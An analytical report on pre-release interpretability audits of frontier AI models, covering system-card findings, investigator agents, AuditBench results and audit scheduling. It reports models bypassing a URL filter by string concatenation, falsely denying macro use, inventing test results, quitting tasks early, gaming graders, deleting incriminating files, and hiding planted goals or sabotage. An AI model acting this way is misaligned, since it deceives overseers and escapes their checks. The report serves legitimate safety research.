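Inhibiting test awareness made an early version of the model somewhat more cooperative with misuse. The effect on deception was small, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it. Even with test awareness inhibited, the model misbehaved less often than Opus 4.6 did normally.

Post-training had increased the model's overeagerness and cheating on tasks, and modestly reduced its deception and destructive actions. The researchers could not explain these changes by tracing them to particular features, partly because the features' effects also changed during training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data found examples that had rewarded the behaviour.

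Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release largely because the model could find and exploit security flaws. The interpretability findings don't appear to have influenced that decision.

### An unresolved finding in Opus 4.7

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after publishing the Mythos Preview card. It had monitored the model's internals with the same general method and repeated the inhibition test. Suppressing test awareness increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in earlier models, according to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, longform.social's summary of Anthropic's document. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not fully resolved the question before release and that more work was needed.

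This is the clearest published case of a model being released before its interpretability audit was complete. The check finished on time, but Anthropic did not have time to find out what the result meant before the release. That follow-up is hard to schedule because nobody knows in advance whether it will be needed.

Anthropic also gave Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the card's alignment section to review. Among other comments, the model wrote that the company had put the assessment together under time pressure, that questions about test awareness remained open, and that there was less evidence from internal use than for some earlier releases. Anthropic broadly agreed, which matters because the model's opinion would be weak evidence by itself.

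### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic expanded the monitoring for its June models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Probes scored every transcript during most of post-training, whereas the April audit had only sampled them. A Claude investigator agent then used a natural language autoencoder on the flagged transcripts to look for places where the model's internal state didn't match its stated reasoning.

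In one case, the model's instructions forbade direct internet access and a filter had blocked a web address. The model wrote that it would just check whether the network was reachable. It then split the address into pieces that the filter would not recognise. This appeared in the descriptions as a "string concatenation trick to bypass URL filter". In another case, the model stopped after one step of a search that was supposed to be exhaustive. The descriptions referred to running out of budget, although the model had 2.43 million tokens left. If that description is accurate, a developer could use it to fix the behaviour.

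The June audit also followed up two cases from April in which Mythos Preview seemed to be thinking about an unseen grader. In one, the model had used macros against instructions, then claimed in an unused line of its script that it hadn't. For Mythos 5, researchers measured how common such thinking was in coding tasks. They adapted the method that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had used for test awareness, with Claude as the judge. They also sorted training tasks by how easily a model could exploit an AI grader.

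In the riskier group, about 24% of episodes showed hidden awareness of a grader, according to Digital Applied (2026). In 6%, the model was trying to satisfy the grader. Both rates rose during training. When researchers steered the model away from thinking about graders, it became less likely to point out its good conduct or say that it was following instructions. Its reward on these tasks also fell. The model had evidently learned to present its work in ways that graders liked, but the solutions stayed much the same.

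Anthropic found little grader awareness in real internal use and did not consider the results a cause for concern. It made no changes to training in direct response. It analyzed a version of Mythos 5 that it says differs from the released one in important ways.

Measuring test awareness was harder. The researchers used probes, descriptions of activations, and follow-up questions asking the model how likely it was that a conversation had been a test. All three methods distinguished tests from real use, but they correlated only weakly with one another. Audits based on real coding sessions showed the least test awareness. Their probe results were close to those for real use, but the other two methods still distinguished them from it. An auditor with time for only one method could therefore reach a different conclusion depending on the method chosen.

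The inhibition test was also less convincing than in 2025. Across 200 scenarios, inhibiting only one of three directions clearly reduced the model's remarks about testing and increased misbehaviour. Inhibiting some of the control directions, which were unrelated to testing, increased misbehaviour about as much. In the transcripts that changed most, the model often noticed a problem in its reasoning and went ahead anyway.

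### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

For Fable 5.1 in September, Anthropic reused the investigator agent from its audit of Claude Opus 5. The agent reviewed transcripts that behavioural monitoring had flagged as concerning, and all the activations came from one early snapshot. Claude grouped the results and people reviewed the groups.

The card lists ten patterns. In one, the model privately represents a scenario as a fake that offers it a chance to act without authorisation, and then does so. In another, it seems to decide on a harmful action before reasoning about whether to take it. Anthropic doesn't say how often the patterns occurred. It considered them consistent with earlier models and not a sign of significant misalignment.

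In one coding session, the model had no way to run code but wrote that one version of a game program "wins decisively" in its runs. The transcript alone shows that this was false. According to the descriptions of its internals, the model also represented the result as invented, which makes the claim look more like a lie than a mistake.

Interpretability is most valuable when a model behaves well for the wrong reasons. The audit would have missed most such cases because it started with transcripts flagged for bad behaviour. Mythos 5's probes scored every transcript, so they were better suited to finding them.

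Anyone using Anthropic's record to plan an audit should also check the system card for November's Fable 5.2 to see which snapshot the researchers examined and whether they measured the effect of the model's awareness of being tested.

### Are repeat audits quicker?

Later audits reused a lot from earlier ones. The next table shows which analyses appear in the four cards with the most published detail.

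| Analysis | Sonnet 4.5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking features by how much they changed in training | Yes | No | No | No |
| Monitoring internals during training | No | Sampled transcripts | Every transcript, for most of post-training | No |
| Descriptions of activations in plain sentences | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Frequency of unspoken test awareness | No | Yes | Yes | No |
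| Inhibiting test awareness | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Approximate pages | 26 | 32 | 34 | 4 |

The first page count comes from *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card and alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. Page counts are a crude measure of effort, but a drop from 34 pages to four is large enough to take seriously.

Anthropic published findings about the internals of seven models between 7 April and 1 September 2026: Mythos Preview, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The first four appeared 9, 42 and 12 days apart. The 9-day and 12-day gaps are shorter than the 20 working days estimated earlier for three people to trace 50 prompts. Anthropic must have overlapped the audits, reused tools or done less in each one, and probably did all three.

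The evidence that repeat audits are quicker is indirect. Building a monitoring system takes work that a team doesn't have to repeat for every model. But Fable 5.1's audit was much smaller than the full June audit. It reported no frequencies and included no steering tests, so its shortness doesn't show that Anthropic could repeat the June audit in less time. A smaller audit may have been reasonable for a model that Anthropic numbered as a minor upgrade.

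Anthropic has investigated new questions as well as repeating earlier checks, at least up to June. The work on graders grew out of two odd transcripts in the April audit. Some discoveries also came from tools meant for other purposes. For example, a probe for boredom flagged an episode of reward hacking in Mythos 5. But test awareness has received the most attention in targeted checks. In November 2025, the card for Claude Opus 4.5 already had separate sections on an inhibition test and a study of deception by omission. Anthropic later reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, with only modest effects on behaviour so far. No published audit has given power-seeking or sabotage the same repeated attention.

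Repeating a test is less useful when the results aren't comparable, and often they aren't. The researchers inhibited test awareness at a strength of 0.1 for Mythos Preview and 0.01, on a similar scale, for Mythos 5. They also changed some of the directions and scenarios. The weaker effect in Mythos 5 could come from the model or from the lower strength. Rates of awareness are also hard to compare, because the April figure is a share of replies and the June figure is a share of word fragments. Running the old version of a test alongside the new one would solve this, though it would take some extra time.

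### What the audits changed

No finding from these audits appears to have delayed or stopped a release. Anthropic put safeguards on Fable 5 because of the model's abilities in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, which it measured with behavioural tests. The audits mattered more during training, when Anthropic repaired some of the tasks that had caused unwanted behaviour in the model. A developer can fix a faulty training task without moving the release date, but if it finds a problem in the last week, it may have to choose between delaying the release and leaving a question unresolved, as with Opus 4.7.

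The Sonnet 4.5 audit also led Anthropic to accept that its behavioural tests might underestimate the risk of harm in real use. The company recommended making white-box audits a standard part of testing before release. Knowing that behavioural tests may have this weakness is useful, but it doesn't establish whether a particular model is safe to release.

OpenAI and Google do not appear to have published an equivalent audit for any of their frontier models. Both may do such work without publishing it, and Google has interpretability researchers and the tools they built for Gemma. The two companies have published many system cards, so anyone making a decision about a particular model should check its card. The public evidence that an interpretability audit can be finished before a frontier release appears to come from a single company describing its own models.

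### How far readers can check the cards

Outsiders can't repeat any of these experiments because Anthropic doesn't release the models' weights. Readers also depend on the company's choice of examples. The Mythos Preview card describes its flagged training episodes as a few out of many more, and the Fable 5.1 card shows two examples from ten patterns. Without knowing how many transcripts the researchers examined, readers can't tell how common a problem is.

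Outsiders can still test the methods, and at least one such test has exposed a weakness. One of the directions for test awareness comes from comparing a sentence about an AI being tested with one about an AI having a conversation. In work that Anthropic cites in its card for Fable 5, Aranguri and Bloom found that this direction may also make a model more friendly and conversational. Anthropic saw the same effect in some of its own experiments.

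The problem casts doubt on a striking example in the Sonnet 4.5 card. When researchers inhibited that direction, the model deleted files that incriminated it. Its answer began "I'd be happy to help", as one would expect if the steering had just made it more agreeable. A reader in 2025 could not have spotted this flaw, but the audit's overall result doesn't depend on the example, because steering along other directions also increased misbehaviour.

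*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on LessWrong, argues that some of Anthropic's verdicts are more confident than its methods warrant, but stresses that this doesn't show the model is unsafe. One concern is that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they evaluate, so they may agree because they share assumptions. This also applies to the white-box work, where Claude models sort the flagged transcripts, investigate them and grade the descriptions. Mythos Preview also reviewed the draft assessment of Opus 4.7. People check the most worrying results, but they seldom see what Claude has filtered out. A developer could test for this by having people read a random sample of the discarded transcripts.

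The critique also argues that Anthropic underestimates test awareness. The three measures of it for Mythos 5 agree only weakly, so it is hard to tell whether the critique is right. Anthropic acknowledges the disagreement and suggests that the methods may be detecting different kinds of awareness or may be unreliable.

Small test sets are another reason for caution, because they can miss rare misbehavior. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that a scheming model's best strategy is usually to misbehave very rarely. If a model misbehaves in none of 100 independent trials, its true rate of misbehavior could still be as high as about 3%. Anthropic has some evidence that its models would struggle with such a strategy. It asked Mythos Preview to take a particular action 1% of the time, without giving it a source of randomness or a method for generating one, and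 the model never did so in 4,000 attempts. But a model could still misbehave rarely without randomness by waiting for a particular opportunity.

Reviewers outside the company are also short of time. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at the Norwegian research institute Simula compared the transparency and verifiability of the Fable 5 card with those of four earlier Anthropic cards and others from OpenAI and Google (Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). Others have narrowed their reviews. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a card of more than 200 pages, concentrates on what had changed because new cards are now so frequent, and Mowshowitz took the same approach to Fable 5.2. This is a sensible way to read a long document every few weeks, but it makes it easy to miss an analysis that the developer has dropped without announcing it. At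 least seven cards before Fable 5.1's included a test of what happens when researchers inhibit a model's awareness of being tested, but Fable 5.1's has no section on it.

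## How much time AI agents save in an audit

Investigator agents already save auditors a lot of labour, but they save less calendar time because some steps of an audit must be done in sequence. In tests, they also miss many of the problems that researchers plant.

### How an investigator agent works

An auditor gives the agent tools and a model to investigate, called the target. The agent picks a tool, questions the target and forms a hypothesis about what might be wrong. It then writes prompts that should trigger the problem if the hypothesis is right. If the problem doesn't appear, the agent tries another hypothesis. When its budget runs out, it reports its conclusions.

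In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The agent could always chat with the target, and the researchers added different tools to see which ones helped. According to their blog post about the work, the agent kept a research log and a list of suspected behaviours. Once it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), it had to narrow its findings to ten guesses.

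One target was sceptical about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent found this bias in 1 of 16 runs. It found the bias in 8 of 16 runs when it could also see which sparse autoencoder features were active in the target. These included features for AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed.

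### People and agents on the same test

In July 2025 Anthropic reported testing an investigator agent on a model that had been trained to conceal a goal. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. It uncovered the goal in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on their early ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

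Human teams had already taken the same test. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained the model on fictional documents listing 52 biases of the systems that score AI responses, including the chocolate bias mentioned earlier. The model learned to do whatever it predicted those systems would score highly. About one in 10,000 of the training documents given to the auditors described these biases, and the auditors' breakthrough came when they found those documents.

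The table shows how long each human team took to reach that point. The agent's time comes from Boyer's (2025) notes for a reading group, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*.

| Auditor | Access | Elapsed working time | Total human effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | Found |
| Team 2 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | 11 hours | 31 hours | Found |
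| Team 3 | Weights and training data | 6 hours | 10 hours | Found |
| Team 4 | Outputs only | Over 14 hours | Over 70 hours | Not found |
| One agent | Chat, training data, interpretability tools | 3–8 hours | – | Found in 13% of runs |
| Many agents combined | Chat, training data, interpretability tools | – | – | Found in 42% of runs |

A single agent therefore took about as long as a successful human team and usually failed. Agents can work unattended, though, and ten running at once take about as long as one. In 2025, agents reduced the hours people had to work on an audit, but there was little sign that they reduced the elapsed time.

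The human teams' times leave out some of the work, because teams 1 and 2 could train their sparse autoencoders before the timed audit began. That step might take days on a frontier model. Marks and colleagues also found that team 1 could have reached the same documents with a simple semantic search of the training data. Team 4, made up of researchers from outside Anthropic, spent 70 hours on the audit, but the time did not make up for its lack of access.

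Running more agents helped less than simple arithmetic would suggest. Boyer's notes describe the combining agent as starting from ten reports. If ten agents each had an independent 13% chance of finding the goal, the chance that at least one report contained the answer would be

$$1-(1-0.13)^{10}\approx 0.75$$

The combined success rate of 42% is well below that. Either the agents tended to fail together, or the combining agent often failed to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. Even 42% may be too high an estimate, because Anthropic used the same test to develop the agent.

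### AuditBench: 56 models with planted behaviours

Success at finding one hidden goal is weak evidence of success at finding others, so Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 different behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model. The behaviours include flattering the user, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training one version of the model on conversations that demonstrate it and another on fictional documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. The weaker method had models imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the stronger one also penalised confessions. The combinations give 56 models.

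The agent investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. People could not have done this even with unlimited time, because someone who has learned the answer can't take the test again. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses matched the planted behaviour.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate across the 56 models |
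|---|---|
| Text completion, with prompts generated in bulk | 58.0% |
| Simulated users, with prompts generated in bulk | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with prompts generated in bulk | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Any of those three methods, with the agent writing its own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, another auditing agent | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Three techniques can get the target to say things it would not say in normal conversation. In text completion, the target continues a piece of raw text instead of answering a question. With simulated users, the target writes the user's messages. Prefilling fixes the first words of the target's answer. In the successful versions, a second AI model wrote up to 100 prompts at a time, and the agent read the results.

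None of the top three tools examines the target's internals. The five white-box tools, which do, helped on average with only one of the four classes of model. Success rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. It stayed at about 34% on models that had learned from conversations and had the same training against confession. On models with the stronger training, white-box tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

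The agent had the most difficulty with models that were trained on conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. Its success rate on these models was 22.2%, averaged over all the tools, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

This result weakens the case that agents will speed up interpretability in particular. Auditors with little time should probably use black-box agents to find suspicious behaviour, and keep white-box work for questions they can't answer from the model's outputs, such as whether the model recognises a test without saying so.

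### Why a useful tool may not help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using the agent, whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools did well on this check but did not improve the agent's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

Agents often underuse the tool they are given. In two thirds of the runs that offered ordinary text completion, the agent never tried it. When agents could prefill the start of the target's response, they often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. Generating prompts in bulk helped because the agent no longer had to keep coming up with good ones.

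A tool can also distract the agent. Targets steered towards honesty often admitted to misconduct they had not been trained to commit, and the agent followed these false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries asked the target about a third as many questions as agents without them. The agent found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri's results.

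Good evidence doesn't help if the agent draws the wrong conclusion from it. One target cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that produced only the answers needed to pass the tests. The sparse autoencoder detected features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and coding and did not look for the cheating.

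Closing this gap takes preparation. The raw output of the white-box tools was too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers built several stages of filtering and tuned them on 12 of the models. A newly trained tool probably won't speed agents up if they first get it in the last week before a release. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that stronger agents may need less of this help. Haiku 4.5 was never a frontier model, and several generations of stronger models have come out since.

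### Planted behaviours and real ones

Two studies from later in 2026 gave agents newer tools and reached different conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the model with the hidden goal and gave agents a natural language autoencoder. Agents with this tool found the cause of the model's behaviour more often than agents without it, and could succeed even without the training data. That is promising for outside auditors, who might get access to a model's activations long before they can search its training data.

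Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. Their system, CHIVE, runs a model on ordinary conversations, picks out something unexpected and has an agent edit the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misread a function in a short piece of code, giving the range of numbers it returned as 2 to 9 instead of 2 to 11 in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30, so the names had caused it.

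Each of these investigations takes 5 to 15 experiments and costs about $1–2. Cheaper agents also produced successful investigations for less than a tenth of the price. At $2 each, a thousand investigations would cost $2,000, so cost need not limit this kind of search.

However, Karvonen and colleagues found that interpretability tools did not help agents predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. The result was the same for agents built from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models. Claude Fable 5 spent a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but the predictions still didn't improve.

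The tools' output usually mentioned both the behaviour and the part of the prompt that caused it. But for edits that changed the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output stated the causal link only 0.6% of the time. Steering could test such a link directly, but the agents were not allowed to steer because that would have been close to running the experiment they were meant to predict. The study is therefore evidence against finding causes by reading activations alone, and it does not show how useful steering would be.

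Planted behaviours could be easier or harder to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's internals, whereas real problems may develop more gradually and leave fainter traces. But real problems could be easier to find in some cases, because most models have had no special training to conceal them. The targets in AuditBench and the Karvonen study were also smaller than frontier models. An agent that finds 58% of planted behaviours in Llama could do much better or much worse on a new Claude or GPT model.

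Boyer's notes suggest that the 2025 agent had trouble finding subtle real problems. When Anthropic tried it on production models, the agent found that they could generate harmful content but missed subtler behaviours such as blackmail.

### Fast audits that miss things

An agent that finishes in an afternoon is no substitute for a slower audit if it misses problems that the slower one would find. Suppose auditors believe there is a 10% chance that a model has a particular serious problem. An agent then looks for it and finds nothing. If $p$ is the chance before the audit and $d$ is the chance that the agent would detect a real problem, the chance that the problem is there after all is

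$$\frac{p(1-d)}{p(1-d)+(1-p)}$$

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behavior, and an agent that never raises a false alarm audits it and finds nothing. With AuditBench's best detection rate, 58%, the chance falls to 4.5%. At the 22.2% average for the hardest models, it falls only to 8%. Neither figure depends on how fast the agent works.

Auditors could use the time they save to run the agent again, but how much this helps depends on why it failed. If every run had an independent 35.5% chance of finding the behaviour, at least one of five runs would succeed 89% of the time. But if the agent always found about a third of the behaviours and never found the rest, five runs would do no better than one. AuditBench's results fall between these two cases. With chat alone, the agent almost always found the concern for animal welfare. It succeeded in only 17 of 64 runs at finding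 a tendency to agree with users even when they were wrong, and it rarely noticed a bias towards giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. For the behaviours it rarely finds, changing the tools is likely to help more than repeating the run.

The success rates also leave out the time spent checking wrong guesses. An agent that succeeds in AuditBench may have made nine wrong guesses and one right one. The researchers know which is right, but the auditor of a frontier model doesn't and has to check all ten. Sixteen runs could produce up to 160 guesses, many of them duplicates. If 40 are distinct and each takes an hour to check, the auditor has a week of extra work.

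A test at Anthropic shows how much the final check by a person can matter. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but did not train them to hide it. An agent based on Petri tested these three models and two harmless ones, generating about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who did not know which models were saboteurs then had two hours to classify them, and got all five right.

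The agent's summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had found clear evidence against the other two, including explicit statements that they meant to commit sabotage, and had almost always flagged it correctly in individual transcripts. But it lost this evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts. The researcher recovered it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

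This was a behavioural audit of models that made little effort to hide, so it didn't test how well agents interpret activations. But the same division of labour could work for an interpretability audit: the agents search widely, and a person spends a few hours on the worst examples. An auditor who reads only the agents' summary would save those two hours but could miss most of the saboteurs.

### Are agents getting better at choosing experiments?

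An agent that chooses its experiments well needs fewer of them, which shortens even the parts of an audit that can't run in parallel. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight AI research tasks, such as choosing training data or fine-tuning a model. The model under test decided which experiments to run and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Each attempt ran one experiment at a time, with up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip.

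Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically reached the same result in less than half the computing time. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months, while the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months.

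Jaffe and Sherburn did not test audits. In their tasks, a model could see its score after each experiment and tell whether it was getting closer, but no such score exists for how well an auditor understands a model. When the researchers hid the score on four of the tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, and the experts had been able to see their scores, but the hidden-score version is closer to an audit.

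The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was real. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its result. In an audit, failing to repeat tests would produce false positives, so auditors should require agents to repeat the important ones.

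Another study from October 2026, *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026), found less evidence of good judgement. Six models read recent research papers, proposed five small experiments for each paper and ranked them, and a separate agent then ran the experiments. Many of the proposed experiments were worthwhile, but Kanke could not show that a model's top choice was better than the first one it had written down. An auditor with time to test only three of an agent's ten guesses should therefore be careful about relying on the agent's ranking.

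TasteVal is still good evidence that agents are getting faster at research, and some of that speedup should carry over to auditing, but it doesn't justify assuming that audit time will halve every three months.

### What parallel agents can and cannot shorten

Parallel agents help most with work that splits into separate cases, such as different prompts, hypotheses or control tests. Agents can also prepare some of the tests. In July 2025 Anthropic described an agent that builds tests for a specified behaviour, and 88% of its attempts produced a test that could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it.

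The steps within one line of inquiry have to happen in order, because an agent can't test a hypothesis before forming it or revise it before seeing the result. Agents also have to wait for instruments to be trained and for the developer's final snapshot.

In the 50-prompt audit worked out earlier, several agents could share about 25 of one person's 36 working days, the part spent on tracing, steering and ruling out false positives. The other 11 days would stay the same. If $n$ agents each work as fast as a trained person, the audit takes

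$$T(n)=11+\frac{25}{n}$$

working days. Ten agents would cut it from 36 days to 13.5, but 100 agents would only cut it to 11.25. Agents can work through the night, which would reduce the 25 days further, but not the 11. The formula also assumes that an agent can trace a prompt as well as a trained person, and no published test appears to have measured this.

Extra agents are also wasteful if they all have the same idea. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes a project in which several Claude agents worked on a research problem and shared their findings. The researchers gave each agent a slightly different starting point, suggesting interpretability tools to one and changes to the training data to another. An auditor could do the same by giving each agent different tools and a different suspicion to investigate. Teamwork doesn't guarantee better ideas. In Kanke's study, a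 set of five proposals cost an average of $23.90 from a team and $15.30 from a single agent, but the teams' proposals were not clearly better overall.

The formula leaves out the time people need to check the agents' work. If a person spent half an hour checking the report for each of the 50 prompts, the audit would take about three more working days. With 100 agents, it would then take about 14 working days, and the checking would take more than ten times as long as the agents' share of the work.

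## Fitting an audit into the release calendar

Auditors can check whether an audit will finish in time with a subtraction:

$$S = D - s - L$$

Here $D$ is the deadline, $s$ is the date the audit starts, $L$ is its length in calendar days, and $S$ is the spare time in days. If $S$ is negative, the audit will be late by $|S|$ days. The latest possible start date is $D-L$. Lengths in working days need to be converted to calendar days first. The 50-prompt audit estimated earlier would take one person 36 working days, or about 50 calendar days, and three people 20 working days, or 28 calendar days.

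The table applies the calculation to Claude Opus 4.7, assuming that the audit started on 17 March 2026, 30 days before the release, using a snapshot of the model. Opus 4.7 is still available, so the table uses the earliest retirement date that Anthropic's usual one-year minimum would allow. The audit lengths are also assumptions. A week might be enough for a targeted check with instruments that already work, four weeks matches the three-person audit, and 12 weeks represents a broad and much larger investigation.

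| Deadline | Date | Spare days, 1-week audit | Spare days, 4-week audit | Spare days, 12-week audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 released | 16 Apr 2026 | 23 | 2 | −54 |
| Successor (Opus 4.8) released | 28 May 2026 | 65 | 44 | −12 |
| Opus 4.7 retired | 16 Apr 2027 at the earliest | 388 | 367 | 311 |

Each day the auditors delay starting reduces each figure by one day. If they had started on release day, even the one-week audit would have finished seven days too late for the release decision. The four-week audit finishes two days before the release, and repeating a single steering test could use up those two days.

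Retirement is an easy deadline to meet, but users benefit from an earlier finding.

Outside auditors seldom know the successor's release date in advance, so they have to plan from past gaps between releases. The Opus and GPT flagships listed earlier provide 15 such gaps. A four-week audit started on release day would have finished by the successor's release in all 15, though twice with no days to spare. A 12-week audit would have finished in time in only two. Early access that let the 12-week audit start 30 days before release would have raised that to 11.

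### Two cases with a 12-week audit

The 12-week length in both of these cases is an assumption.

If a 12-week audit of Claude Fable 5 had started on the day of the model's release, 9 June 2026, it would have ended on 1 September, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.1. The auditors would have been reporting on a model that had just been replaced.

Even that result assumes an uninterrupted audit. On 12 June the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all users. It restored Fable 5 on 1 July. Outside auditors who relied on Anthropic's ordinary service would have lost 19 days and finished on 20 September. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, so an in-house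 team could have lost some members.

In the second case, Opus 4.7, a 12-week audit started on release day, 16 April, would have ended on 9 July, six weeks after Opus 4.8 came out. Starting 30 days earlier, as in the table, would have moved the end to 9 June, which is still 12 days after Opus 4.8 and is the day Anthropic released Fable 5.

The auditors would have had to start on 5 March to finish by 28 May, or on 22 January to finish before Opus 4.7 was released. The January date is two weeks before Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.6, and there may have been no useful snapshot of Opus 4.7 to examine by then.

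Anthropic released Opus 4.7 with an open question about how test awareness affects deception. A follow-up on that question alone could have run for up to six weeks after the release and still finished before Opus 4.8 came out.

If an audit would take longer than the time available before the release, auditors and developers can start earlier, ask fewer questions, continue after the release, audit at fixed intervals, or delay the release. Reusing prompts and findings from the previous model's audit helps with any of these.

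### Starting on an early snapshot

An early start gains time without making the audit smaller or the release later, but the auditors still have to recheck the final snapshot. If the final snapshot arrives on date $F$, and repeating the key tests and writing up take $r$ days, the audit ends on

$$\max(s+L,\; F+r)$$

whichever of the two dates is later. By the earlier estimates, $r$ is five working days, or a week. If a developer keeps adjusting a model until two days before its release, the recheck will be late however early the audit began. An audit plan should therefore include a date after which the developer stops changing the model, as well as a date for the first snapshot.

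OpenAI has begun to require some safety evidence well before release. The *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes "a blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use", so staff could not use the model until it had been through the evaluation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Neither document promises an interpretability audit, but a team that must produce evidence during training has a reason to give auditors a snapshot of the model then.

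OpenAI also collects evidence from its models' internals during training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), classifiers read the model's activations at every word fragment it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company requires this monitoring for training and evaluations that involve tools when the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity being monitored. An auditor who received the flagged transcripts would know where to look from the first day.

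Outsiders may soon be able to start early too. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, whose staff are to work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. If the same arrangement covers later models, the assessors won't have to negotiate security from scratch for each one.

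Further training can change what the auditors found, as it did between snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The recheck should reveal such a change if the auditors repeat the right tests. Besides the tests that found a problem, they should repeat some that found nothing, because late training can introduce a problem that the early snapshot didn't have. If several results come out differently, the early work is no longer a sound basis for a release decision, and a week is too short to redo it.

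### Asking fewer questions

Cutting the Opus 4.7 audit from 12 weeks to one would deliver the result 23 days before the next frontier model's release instead of 54 days after it. Most of the time saved comes from replacing the broad investigation with a targeted check, which can examine one question thoroughly but doesn't cover any others.

The testing of Fable 5's safeguards shows that thorough testing can address the wrong question. Before release, Anthropic looked hard for universal jailbreaks, techniques that unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic reported that outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours on a bug bounty without finding one, although the UK AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short initial test.

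Amazon researchers then found a narrow technique that got the model to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report and imposed the export controls three days after the release. Anthropic considered the technique minor, and every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. But the government considered it serious enough to take Fable 5 off the market. Testers had spent 1,000 hours looking for something broader, which had not prepared anyone for this technique. That testing was behavioural, but a targeted interpretability check can also miss problems it isn't looking for.

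An audit's questions can also become outdated. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that about half of the computer-use tasks in its training rewarded cheating or left an opening for it. Older models could not find these openings, and Anthropic had not checked again with newer ones. A short audit that repeats last year's questions has the same problem, since a reassuring answer last year may only mean that the model was less capable then.

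It makes sense to shorten an audit by keeping the questions whose answers could change the release decision and postponing those asked only because the tools for them are ready. For Opus 4.7, that would have meant finding out whether the extra deception appears in ordinary use.

When this approach fails, the problem is usually in an area the audit never covered, and someone else finds it, such as a user, another tester or a monitoring system. Auditors should therefore publish the questions they dropped. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the audit missed the problem or never looked for it.

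### Continuing after the release

An audit that continues after release has several more weeks and can include evidence from real use, which a model is less likely to treat as a test. But it protects users only if somebody has the power to restrict the model when the auditors find a problem.

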